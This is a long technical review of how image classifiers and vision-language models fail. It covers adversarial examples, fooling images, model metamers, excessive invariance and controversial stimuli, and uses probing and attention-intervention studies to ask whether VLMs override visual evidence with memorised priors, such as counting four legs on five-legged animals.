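*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". The altered image x′ must usually satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ < ε, where x is the original image, ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a small limit. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly until the change is added, although the two versions look identical to people.

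The weakness isn't limited to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have it too, and simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where the xᵢ are the pixel values, from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 0.01, the score can move by up to 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 15, which would be enough to reverse most decisions. This happens only if all the changes push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.04. A network can therefore seem stable under random noise and still fail on a change that a search has found.

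An adversarial example exposes a lack of stability, but it doesn't reveal which features the network was using.

### Predictive features that people don't use

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* took the errors as a sign that classifiers hadn't learned the concepts behind the labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead attributed them to "non-robust features", patterns in photographs that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. People don't use these patterns, but training a network only to get labels right doesn't discourage it from using them.

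Their main experiment trained networks on images that look mislabelled. For example, a search might alter a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat. The researchers then label the altered photograph "cat" and add it to a new training set. It still looks like a dog to a person, so the small change is the only useful evidence for "cat". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained only on such images did well on new, unaltered photographs. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

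*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this training set. In the first, only the non-robust features predicted the label. In the second, the visible content also predicted the label, but misleadingly. If every altered dog was labelled "cat", for example, a network could learn that dog shapes mean "cat" and then fail on real photographs. Networks trained on this second version still learned the non-robust features.

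Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on these images were less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on ordinary photographs, as we would expect if the features carry real information.

The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one trained on different photographs. Both networks can learn the same patterns because the patterns are in the data. But the theory may not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes a separate category, "adversarial bugs", which use no pattern in the data and exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights. The training experiment shows that many adversarial changes contain predictive features, but it doesn't rule out others that don't.

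### Confident labels for meaningless images

A fooling image is built without a starting photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for images x′ that maximise pₖ(x′), the probability a classifier gives to label k. The program made random changes to a collection of images and kept the highest-scoring image for each label.

They ran the search in two ways. In the first, the program changed each pixel separately, which produced images like television static. In the second, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already used the second method to draw recognisable objects by choosing the pictures they liked, so if its images look meaningless, the reason isn't that the method can't draw objects.

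The team tested AlexNet, a CNN with 1,000 labels. Its median confidence over all labels was 88.11% for the patterns, which was similar to its confidence on real photographs. The median for the static was only 21.59%, but static images still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 labels. A smaller network trained on handwritten digits was easier to fool, and its confidence in unrecognisable images reached 99.99% within 50 rounds of the search.

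These confidence figures are less strange than they sound. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, and it has no label for "none of these". The confidence in label k depends only on how far its score is above the others:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − sₖ)), summed over every other label j.

If the score for "starfish" is 12 points above each of the other 999 scores, the model's confidence is 99.4%. The image needs to resemble a starfish more than it resembles any other class, but it may not resemble one closely.

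Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit networks with an added label for fooling images, but even after many rounds, the search found new images that fooled the retrained networks.

The patterns often contained a recognisable fragment of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had orange on blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated a fragment several times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The researchers concluded that the network relied more on small and medium-sized features than on the overall structure of objects, which fits the later results on local shape. However, a fooling image shows only that certain features are enough for a label, and the network may also use others when it classifies a photograph.

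### Whether people can guess the label

If a network calls a pattern a baseball because of the red stitching, a person might be able to work out the label. Zhou and Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), using 48 of the patterned images. Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, 200 people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When people had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. The result was almost the same when people were simply asked "What is this?", so it didn't depend on their trying to think like a machine.

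Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to how the second result was counted in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing blindly would be counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

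Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead. The last column of the table shows their figures adjusted for lucky guesses. If people know the network's label for a share k of images and guess on the rest, then k = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Images and choices | Agreement | Chance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
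| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static: 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels: 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5% |

The first three rows use the same 48 images, but the adjusted figure falls from 48% to 8% across them. It would stay about the same if people identified what the network identified, so the drop suggests that people mostly rule out labels that don't fit. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but it could also be many other things.

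A new experiment supported this explanation. For ten of the patterns, Dujmović and colleagues offered people the network's label alongside three others, each naming an object that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, the choices for a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano also included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the other labels were random. Chance was 25%. The researchers chose the competing labels by eye, and labels that fit an image better than the network's will inevitably lower agreement. But those labels were also available to the network, which classified the curve as a volcano with over 99% confidence.

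The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. Each label has several fooling images, and agreement fell below chance when the team used the ones people considered least typical. Agreement was at chance for new static images that the team made to fool AlexNet and another network, although Zhou and Firestone had found some agreement on their eight static images.

Even images that fooled nearly all of ten different networks didn't make people agree with the networks. Two networks gave such an image the same label more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the competing labels shared visible features. Many networks can therefore share features that people ignore or find inconclusive.

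The two sides disagree more about what to call the data than about the data itself. People and networks both respond to some of the same colours and textures in the patterned images, but those features determine a network's answer and not a person's. Neither result is evidence against the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns tiny changes to photographs. Altered digits and images of static are closer to what that theory covers, and agreement between people and networks was weak on those images.

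Tiny changes to an image can also affect human judgements, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In an earlier experiment that Dujmović and colleagues describe, people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds, and their accuracy dropped by less than 10%. Networks mislabelled the same photographs with high confidence.

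### Different images with the same activations

Adversarial examples reveal changes that affect a network too much, while metamers reveal changes that do not affect its response. The term comes from research on human vision, where two physically different lights can look the same colour because they produce the same response in the eye. *MAME* (2025) credits Jenelle Feather and colleagues with the first comparisons between the metamers of deep networks and human perception, in 2019.

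The main experiment came later. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and changed it to minimise

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖,

where F gives the activations at one chosen layer and x is a natural photograph. Each layer computes its output only from the layers before it. If two images produce the same activations at one layer, everything after that layer must match as well, including the label.

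If a network ignored only what people ignore, a metamer of a cat photograph would still look like a cat. It need not look like the same photograph, so this test is more lenient than asking whether people can tell the two images apart. The team made metamers from several layers of ten vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories.

People recognised the metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy on metamers from the latest layers fell to near chance, about 6% with 16 categories. Many of these images looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs. The metamers' activations usually correlated almost perfectly with those for the photograph, so a poor match doesn't explain the result.

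Networks trained on repainted photographs to rely less on texture had metamers that were just as hard to recognise, even though this training had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label to images that a search has altered to mislead it. People recognised the metamers of networks trained this way more often, though still less often than photographs.

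Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too, and the ones they could recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this conclusion by showing that even late-layer metamers could look natural and recognisable when the search had to match several networks at once.

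How alien a network appears depends partly on which matching images a search finds. If a metamer of a cat photograph looks like noise, the network can't distinguish the two at the layer tested. But the search starts from noise and may stop at the nearest match, so most images that the network confuses with the photograph may not look like noise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a different search for changes that a network ignores. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than the metamers, even though these images differed more from the original photographs.

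Passing the test also proves little. Feather and colleagues note that a system that simply copied its input would pass, since its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### When the content changes and the response doesn't

A network that ignores too many differences between images will miss some that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for images with completely different content that produce exactly the same response from the network.

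They built a classifier that loses no information, so that a program can run it backwards from its output to the image. Its output has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000, which they call zₛ, are the scores for the labels, and the classifier ignores the rest, zₙ. To make a test image, they took the scores from one photograph and everything else from another:

x′ = F⁻¹(zₛ from photograph A, zₙ from photograph B).

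The researchers built x′ so that the classifier would give it the same 1,000 probabilities as photograph A. The result looked like photograph B, although it should still have shown A's object if the probabilities captured what makes A a picture of that object. The researchers could match almost any picture to any set of probabilities.

The classifier's unusual design isn't the cause of the failure. The classifier was about as accurate as common networks, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG-19. The team also found the same failure in a standard network, ResNet-152, using a search that matched the scores approximately. But x′ combines numbers that might never occur together in a real photograph, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would confuse real photographs of A and B.

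Jacobsen and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a network only for predicting labels. Once a few features predict them well enough, training no longer pushes the network to use others. To test this, the team added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on these training images. On new images without the pixel, it got 73.8% wrong, although the digits were still legible. In another test, the background texture revealed the digit instead. When the team then shuffled the textures, the error rate was 87.8%.

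They also changed the objective so that the ignored numbers, zₙ, contained as little information about the label as possible. With the pixel removed, this reduced the invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%, so the network had learned more about the digits' shapes.

With no limit on the size of the change, the same image can show both kinds of failure. Suppose an image looks like a dog but a classifier labels it a cat. The classifier has given it a different label from an ordinary dog image, though both show a dog, and the same label as an ordinary cat image, though the two show different animals.

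Training a classifier to resist one kind of adversarial image can make it more vulnerable to another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to ignore all small changes are easier to fool with small changes that do alter the content. For example, a few strokes can turn one digit into another, and a classifier trained to ignore changes of that size will miss the difference.

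A VLM that outputs "four" for a five-legged dog makes a similar error, but matching answers are weaker evidence than matching scores. The VLM's activations may differ between a four-legged dog and a five-legged one, whereas the scores from Jacobsen's classifier cannot distinguish the images it was given.

### Images on which two models disagree

All of these tests need someone to decide what an image really shows. Researchers can assume that a tiny change to an image leaves its label the same, but a larger change may alter it. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) avoid this problem by searching for images on which two models disagree, so at least one model must be wrong whatever the right answer is.

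For models A and B and labels a and b, the search maximises

c = min{p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)}.

Here each model gives every label a separate probability, so it can also report two objects or none. Suppose A gives 95% to "7" and 2% to "3", while B gives 10% to "7" and 90% to "3". The four values are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, and the score c is the lowest of them, 0.90. If B also gave 95% to "7", the last value would be 0.05, and so would the score. The researchers kept images with a score of at least 0.75.

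One study compared nine models that classify handwritten digits, using 100 ordinary digits and 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image. The study then measured how well each model's probabilities correlated with these ratings.

When two standard classifiers disagreed about an image, people usually saw no digit in it, so both classifiers were wrong, although one of them had also trained on pictures that weren't digits. When a standard classifier disagreed with a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, people almost always recognised the digit that the generative model had named. A generative model also predicted people's ratings best overall.

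A second experiment compared seven models of small colour photographs with ratings from 60 people. The model that best predicted the ratings was a hybrid, trained both to classify images and to learn which images are likely. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

The ranking depends on the mix of images. On ordinary digits alone, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative model that ranked first overall. The experiments are good evidence that learning what images look like helps a model reject nonsense as people do, but they don't show that human vision works the same way.

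Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, applied the approach to faces. They trained six networks of the same design on different tasks, such as identifying people, classifying objects, or working out the 3D shape and lighting behind a picture. Then 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two looked. Half of the sets contained random faces, and the other half contained faces chosen by a search to make the networks' predictions differ.

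For each network m, the search tried to increase

r(m, second copy of m) − the highest r(m, any other network),

where r is the correlation between two networks' predictions. The second copy had the same training but different random starting weights. Using it steers the search towards differences between the training tasks and away from quirks of a single network.

The six networks predicted people's judgements about equally well for random computer-generated faces seen from the front, but differed clearly for controversial faces. When the faces had varied poses, the gap between the 3D network and one trained to reconstruct images grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale. Random faces were enough to single out one network when the pictures were photorealistic and varied.

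The team also ran a simulation in which another copy of one network replaced the human participants, to test whether the analysis could identify which network had produced the judgements. It succeeded more often with controversial faces than with random ones, for all three types of face. This comparison may favour the controversial sets, because the researchers made 36 of them for each type and used their success in this simulation to choose the 12 for the experiment, but didn't select the random sets this way.

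Across all the faces, three networks were statistically tied for best: the 3D network, one trained to identify people in real photographs, and one trained to classify objects. Controversial images can reveal differences between networks that ordinary images don't, but they don't always identify a single best network.

### Colour patterns and VLMs

Most of these methods need access to a network's activations or probabilities, which the makers of commercial VLMs rarely provide. A fixed rule can also make images that people and models treat differently. Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026) overlaid photographs with fine stripes or grids that break up each colour in *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*. One pattern replaces each small block of the picture with black, white and coloured parts that add up to the block's original colour. The pixel values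 change greatly, but people can often still recognise the animal or building, especially from a distance.

The team tested nine open VLMs from the Gemma 3, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL families. On photographs of 19 common animals, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 50% at the mildest levels of distortion. Within a family, using a larger language model helped little. On some of the patterns, 61 people saw each image for three seconds and were much more accurate than the models. Both the people and the models had a list of animals to choose from.

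People often step back or squint to see such pictures better. The researchers imitated this by blurring the images, or by shrinking and re-enlarging them, before giving them to Gemma-3-12B. This recovered part of the lost accuracy on two of the three patterns tested. Shrinking the image eightfold worked best and raised accuracy by more than 30% at one of the stronger levels. It barely helped with the third pattern, in which red, green and blue stripes covered a grey version of the photograph.

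Blurring can't add information about the animal, so the distorted images already contained enough for Gemma to identify it, but the model failed to extract that information through the fine pattern. In most of the counterfeit tests, by contrast, a model can recall a well-known wrong answer instead of relying on the image. Qwen3-VL-30B still showed a few signs of recall here, sometimes responding to distorted pictures by naming a famous Chinese landscape painting or Jackson Pollock.

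A model with image tools could blur the picture itself. Basoc and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a tool for running code, but its accuracy didn't improve whether using the tool was optional or required. They infer that the model didn't recognise that its perception was unreliable. That would explain why it didn't use the optional tool, but required use didn't help either, so the model may also not have known which edit to make.

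## Whether the visual evidence is inside the model but overridden

When a VLM answers "four" about a five-legged dog, the error could arise at several points. The vision encoder may have lost the extra leg, so the language model never received information about it. The visual tokens may have contained the leg, but the language model didn't turn them into a count. Or the model may have had a usable count and answered from its prior anyway.

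Two kinds of observation help to separate these explanations.

| What went wrong | Can researchers read the leg from the encoder's output? | Does weakening the prior produce the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the leg | No | No |
| The model had the leg but didn't use it | Yes | No |
| The prior overrode a usable count | Yes | Yes |

A model's error can come from both weak visual evidence and a prior, because a prior matters more when the evidence is weak. Vo and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 78 people by showing them pictures of normal and altered animals. People who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly on 50% of the altered animals and gave the usual number on about a third. Those who had two seconds were right on 94% and gave the usual number on 5%. Both groups knew how many legs a dog has, so the difference came from how well they could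 see the pictures.

### What probes and interventions can show

To distinguish four legs from five in a model's activations, a linear probe can compute

P(five legs) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain information that predicts the label.

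The model may still not use that information. Suppose one number in h is 1 for five-legged animals and 0 for all others. A probe would find it easily, but the number can't affect the answer if the next layer multiplies it by zero. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with the label, such as traces of image editing. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it can't detect.

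In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the model runs and measure the effect on its answer. If replacing the output of one component changes the answer from "red" to "blue", that component can influence the choice, which a probe alone can't establish. But an intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers need a comparison, such as an equally large change elsewhere in the network.

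### Reading leg counts from the activations

Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open VLM with a 400-million-parameter encoder and a 500-million-parameter language model. They made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 and tested them on 696. They also cropped the animal pictures to their lower half, and made a separate set of pictures with four or five plain rectangles.

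| Correct | Whole animal | Lower half | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connecting network | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the whole five-legged animals, although a probe could usually distinguish them from four-legged ones. This model's encoder therefore probably kept the information about the extra leg. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge.

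The results for rectangles cast doubt on that conclusion. There is no usual number of rectangles, and the probe on the last layer was perfectly accurate, yet the model still got about a third of the answers wrong. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was 34 points for the rectangles and 39 for the whole animals. A model can evidently fail to use readable information even when no prior overrides it.

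The results from cropping the animals support the same conclusion. Cropping reduced the share of "four" answers on five-legged animals from 99.43% to 78.30%, but overall accuracy also fell. The prior seems to have determined which wrong answer the model gave, but the model would probably have been wrong even without the prior because it counts poorly.

The comparison between probe and model is also uneven. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and chose between only two options, while the model could answer with any number. Since an image generator had added the fifth leg, the probe may have detected signs of the edit. The probe's input was also an average over many positions in the network, while the model computes its answer from the last position, which the information may never have reached.

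### Probing for mirages

*Mirage Probes* tests whether activations reveal something more general, namely whether a model relied on the image at all. The study extends the idea of a mirage from missing images to ones that are present. The researchers asked each question with and without the image and labelled the with-image response by comparing the two:

- It was "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words. The measure of similarity compares how often each word occurs, and had to exceed 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
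- It was "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said that it couldn't answer.
- It was "ambiguous" if the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer, or used different words, with it. The researchers left these cases out.

A probe trained on such labels might learn only which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. Some wordings led to a mirage-like response and others did not, so they could pair one of each for the same image and nearly the same question.

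The table shows the results for two models on these pairs, based on the vectors that pass from one layer of the language model to the next. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Probe accuracy | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, one response | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, difference within a pair | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
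| Qwen3-VL-32B, one response | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, difference within a pair | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The high figures come from an easier task, in which the probe compares two responses, one of which is known to be a mirage. Given a single response from Qwen, the probe was only slightly better than chance on two of the three benchmarks.

The paper hypothesizes two kinds of mirage. In a "textual bias", the model answers from the wording of the question without representing any false visual content. In a "spurious image", it builds an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. Removing guessable questions from a benchmark would address only the textual kind. The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions give few clues to the answer. But VQA-RAD also differs in format, with yes-or-no and open questions instead of multiple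 choice, so the probe results alone are weak support for the hypothesis.

The labelling rule is a bigger problem. Suppose a model replies that there is no sign of pneumonia when it has no X-ray. If it then receives a healthy X-ray, reads it correctly and gives the same reply, the rule labels that reply a mirage. Conversely, a model may report that an image is missing but still answer from its prior when given the image, and the rule would label that answer a non-mirage.

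The label therefore depends heavily on how the model reacts to a missing image, and the probe may have learned which question wordings make the model object. The researchers checked that a simple classifier using only the words of the responses couldn't match the paired probes, but this wouldn't detect a cue in the question. They also tried two other labelling rules and kept this one because it gave the highest probe accuracy, which probably inflates the reported figures somewhat.

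### Changing what the answer draws on

If a model has the visual evidence but underuses it, directing the model to the relevant part of the image should help. Alzahrani and colleagues first measured attention from the position that produces the answer to the parts to be counted. Attention per visual token was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. Easier pictures could explain this difference, since a clearly visible part may both attract attention and be easy to count.

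They therefore increased the attention directly. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of weights. In a head, the weight of a visual token is proportional to exp(z), where z is a raw score. Adding log α to z multiplies that weight by α before the head rescales all its weights to add up to 1. If the relevant tokens had 10% of a head's attention, α = 3 would raise their share to

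0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90) = 25%.

The team did this in the 5 to 10% of heads that already favoured the relevant area most. In some settings, they also blocked those heads from attending to the rest of the picture.

Accuracy on the altered pictures rose in all 14 open models, by 0.9 to 5.8 points and an average of 3.3, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.0 points. These effects are small, and each is the best result from 12 settings tried on the same pictures, so chance probably contributed. Alzahrani and colleagues call the test an upper bound for this reason. People had marked the parts to be counted, so the intervention effectively gave the model their location, although Alzahrani and colleagues argue that it adds no information.

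A Princeton team did the reverse and blocked the evidence for the prior (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*). They used tools that translate a visual token's vector into related words. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some tokens translate to "peacock" and others to "legs". The researchers stopped the model from attending to the "peacock" tokens while it produced the answer. As a comparison, they blocked the same number of tokens that matched neither the animal nor its legs. The table shows the results for counting legs in a mix of normal and altered pictures.

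| Correct | Nothing blocked | Other tokens blocked | Animal tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% |

Blocking the animal tokens raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points, while blocking other tokens lowered it by about 4. On normal pictures, blocking the animal tokens lowered Qwen's accuracy from 68.2% to 63.5%, so the overall gain must have come from the altered pictures. This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors and that the models could have counted correctly in those cases. Recognising the animal doesn't explain all the errors, since Qwen still got more than half of the answers wrong.

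### When the image overrides the prior

With colours, the conflict often goes the other way. Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) made pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 of these pictures in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* to test five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They asked the models either what colour the object in the picture was or what colour that kind of object usually is.

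The models answered the question about the picture well. When asked about the usual colour, they were right 92 to 96% of the time with a normally coloured picture but only 18 to 56% with a recoloured one. They often answered with the colour shown, blue, instead of the usual colour, red.

Models may do better on colour than on counting because the visual evidence for colour is stronger. A colour covers a whole object, while an extra leg is a small detail that the model has to locate and count. In the Princeton study, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 81% on identifying animals' colours and 33% on counting their legs, with altered pictures in both sets.

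Golovanevsky and colleagues, and later Ortu and colleagues (2026), had already shifted models between the visible and the remembered answer by changing their activations. Lietzow and colleagues wanted to find out which components the choice depends on. Their procedure for one attention head was:

1. They selected a picture for which the model answered both questions correctly, for example "blue" for this strawberry and "red" for strawberries in general.
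2. They ran both questions with that picture and stored the head's output at the last position, where the model chooses its answer.
3. They ran the question about the usual colour again, but replaced the head's output with the one stored from the question about the picture. The rest of the network ran as usual.
4. They measured how far this moved the model from "red" towards "blue".

The measure uses Δ, the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue":

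R = (Δ_replaced − Δ_usual) / (Δ_picture − Δ_usual).

Suppose Δ is 6 for the question about the usual colour, −4 for the question about the picture, and 5 after the replacement. Then R = (5 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.1, so this one head moved the model a tenth of the way to the other answer. The researchers also made the replacement in the opposite direction and repeated the procedure for every head.

Most heads had almost no effect, but 2.5 to 4.8% of them, mostly in the second half of the network, had a strong one. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible colour. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture, so the models could still recognise and name colours. These heads therefore seem to supply the remembered colour.

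Some of these heads do this by changing which information reaches the answer, and later ones do it by writing the colour word more or less directly. The first kind shifts attention between the image and the text in the Qwen and LLaVA models but not in PaliGemma, although the result is similar.

The experiment covers only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly. For the smallest Qwen model, that is at most 18% of the set, or about 83 pictures. The results explain how a model correctly recalls the usual colour despite the image, but they don't directly explain why a model asked to count the legs in a picture gives the usual number. The same heads might be responsible. Switching them off during a counting question would test this directly. According to Lietzow and colleagues, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure by replacing activations, but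 didn't test individual heads.

### Examples in the prompt

Researchers can also try to weaken a prior by putting solved examples in the prompt. If a few pictures of odd animals, labeled with the correct leg counts, fix the errors, the model could probably count already. Vo and colleagues report in their main text that examples don't help, while the Princeton team reports large gains from them.

Vo and colleagues gave two models examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, each with its correct leg count. They then added a statement that the counts had been verified, and finally a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

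| | o4-mini correct | o4-mini usual answer | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| Two examples, "verified" | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| "Verified" examples and hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

GPT-4.1 gained almost 16 points from two example pictures. The claim that examples don't help fits only o4-mini, whose responses sometimes contradicted the counts given in the examples.

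With the hint, o4-mini almost never gave the usual answer, but its accuracy rose to only 8% because 79% of its answers were now other wrong numbers. Even without relying on its prior, it couldn't count the legs. GPT-4.1 did much better at 61%, but that may include guesses, since 68 of the 91 test animals were five-legged mammals and a model that always answered "five" would score 75%.

The Princeton team designed its test to prevent such guessing.

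| | Vo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Counting legs | Counting legs, colours, sign shapes, directions, positions |
| Models | o4-mini, GPT-4.1 | Open models from five families |
| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 1 to 32 |
| Answers in the examples | Four and five | All possible answers, in balanced numbers where possible |
| Test pictures | Altered | Altered and normal |

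With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones, averaged over the five tasks. On counting alone, it gained 29.4 points on altered pictures. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

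Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. That may be partly right, but the choice of model also matters. With 16 varied examples, Qwen2.5-VL 32B gained only 1.0 point on counting legs and InternVL3.5 38B gained 0.6. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem enough to explain o4-mini's resistance, because turning on reasoning in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 made no consistent difference to how much they gained. Testing o4-mini with 16 varied examples would help settle the question.

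The wording of the prompts could also have affected the size of the gain. The Princeton team's counting question included the sample answer "{4}" to show the required format, and four is the usual number for most mammals. Vo and colleagues used "{9}". The "4" may have made the model more likely to give the usual answer when there were no examples, leaving more room for improvement.

Several checks suggest that the models did learn from the content of the examples. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 32B on counting legs, again with normal and altered pictures mixed:

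| Examples in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| 16 animals with leg counts | 54.4% |
| 16 pictures of plain shapes with counts | 43.5% |
| 16 animals with colours | 34.6% |
| 16 blank images with leg counts | 28.4% |

Plain shapes, with no odd animals, produced about half of the full gain. Examples of counting alone seem to have made the model more likely to count. When the team kept the 16 animals but blocked the tokens for the legs in the test picture, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3%, so the improved answers depended on that part of the image.

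A model could still improve without counting accurately. It might learn from the examples that some animals are abnormal, notice that the one in the question looks odd, and guess a number other than the usual one. Since the possible answers run from one to five, such a guess would be right about 25% of the time on altered pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 4.2% to 35.8% on these, which isn't far above 25%. Gemma-4 31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, which is hard to explain unless it counted the legs in many of them.

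The gains were smaller for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. Examples didn't reliably improve accuracy on these pictures, and lowered it for 10 and 15 shapes. The team concludes that examples can get a model to use an ability it already has but can't make up for a weak one.

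## What failing or passing such a test shows

A wrong answer about a counterfeit is evidence of recall only if the model could see the altered detail and understood the question. Both conditions depend on the model and the picture, so the same mistake can be stronger evidence of recall in one study than in another.

### Could the model see the difference?

In 2024, leading models often missed small details even in simple drawings. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four of them seven tasks inspired by eye tests, using lines, circles, squares and letters. For example, the models had to count the crossings of two lines, or say which letter of a word had a red oval around it. The models averaged 58.07% on this benchmark, BlindTest, where guessing would give 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%.

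Despite the title, the models weren't blind. Most did better when the shapes or letters were farther apart, and some reached nearly 100% accuracy. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) disliked the title and framing, including a line comparing the models, at worst, to a blind person making educated guesses.

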